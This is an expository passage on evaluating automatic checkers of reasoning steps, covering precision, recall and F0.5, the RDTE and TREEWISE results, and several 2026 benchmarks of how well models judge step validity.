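Weir and colleagues used RDTE to test automatic step checkers. Two numbers describe such a checker. *Precision* is the share of the steps it accepts that are good, and *recall* is the share of the good steps that it accepts. A checker can get perfect recall by accepting everything, so a useful summary must combine the two. They used a score called F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

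F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

For Entailer's 11-billion-parameter model on science questions, precision was 0.45 and recall 0.68. The formula gives 0.3825 / 0.7925, or 0.48, which the paper reports as 48. The last column of the table gives F1, a more common score that weights the same precision and recall equally.

| Step checker, science questions | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
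|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer-11B | 45% | 68% | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric and examples | 55% | 90% | 59 | 68 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4's labels | 68% | 57% | 66 | 62 |

GPT-4 scores higher on F1 because it finds nearly all the good steps, but the small model scores higher on F0.5 because fewer of the steps it accepts are bad.

F0.5 suits backward chaining because the search usually has spare candidates. Suppose the model writes ten steps for a hypothesis and three are good. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the three, two remain. If it wrongly accepts a bad one, the system may spend time supporting that step's premises, and the step may end up in the winning chain. Recall still matters, because an overly strict checker can leave the right option with no chain.

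More than half of the steps that Entailer's checker accepted failed the rubric. On HotpotQA its precision was 33%, not far above the 27% of steps in the whole dataset that were good. These results support the suspicion that Entailer's step scores are too high, although the test put Entailer at a disadvantage because it was trained on a looser standard and the steps came from other models.

### Better checkers in a working system

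GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to check the hundreds of steps a search produces for each question. Weir and colleagues had it use the rubric to label about 24,000 steps for each subject, then trained cheaper models on those labels, including a RoBERTa text classifier (the small model in the table) and a version of ChatGPT. They used both as checkers in TREEWISE, the successor to NELLIE, and compared the results with those of an otherwise identical system that used the older checkers.

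| | Accuracy, old checkers | Accuracy, new checkers | Chain quality, old | Chain quality, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, with WorldTree facts | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank, with Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, with Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

On EntailmentBank with WorldTree, the gain is about 22 questions out of 340. Accuracy rose in all three settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In this system, rejecting more bad steps improved the answers as well as the explanations.

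The gains in chain quality are less certain. To measure quality, GPT-4 scored every step with the rubric, and each chain got the score of its weakest step. The new checkers were trained on GPT-4's labels, so they would tend to choose chains that GPT-4 scores highly, including any that don't deserve it. Human ratings of the same chains would show how much of the improvement is real.

### How well newer models judge steps

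*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is the most relevant recent test. It had people label 2,044 steps of written reasoning by whether the supplied text supported each one, then measured how well other models could make the same judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 81, GPT-5.4 had 79, and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B had 77. Llama-3.1-8B had only 46.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary steps, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose reasoning on which three other models had disagreed. Stronger models have also come out since. About half of the reasoning samples with an unsupported step still reached the right answer, so checking only the answers would have missed those steps.

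When the models had to identify which of four kinds of error a step contained, Gemini's score fell to 72 and GPT-5.4's to 58. In the tests of logical reasoning, one of the two most common errors was drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises supported, such as treating something possible as certain. Entailer's chains risk the same error whenever they move from "sometimes" to a general claim.

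Instructions make a large difference to how well a model judges chains. Gemma's F1 rose from 69 to 77 when its prompt described the kinds of error to look for. On RDTE's science questions, replacing a short prompt with the full rubric and examples raised GPT-4's F0.5 from 44 to 59 but lowered the weaker ChatGPT's from 43 to 36. For small models, training seems to work better than instructions. Qwen3-8B went from 50 to 71 on the GRACE test after training on labelled steps.

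Long reasoning is harder to check than a step with two premises. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, had GPT-5 look for errors in 13 long pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences. With one prompt, it found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. With another prompt, it found only 4% of the errors. Chen and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision, whereas F0.5 favors precision. Both choices are meant to avoid letting a bad step through, because Chen and colleagues count errors found, while Weir and colleagues count good steps accepted.

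Models still tend to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is plausible, the weakness that BARDA exposed in GPT-4. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on this problem, where systems judge whether arguments in 12 languages are valid, regardless of whether their content is believable.

A correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs made of equations. GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 when it only had to judge whether a proof was correct, but 0.82 when it also had to explain each step of a correct proof. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.98 to 0.76. Developers who show users a checker's reasons for accepting a step should therefore test those reasons separately from its verdicts.
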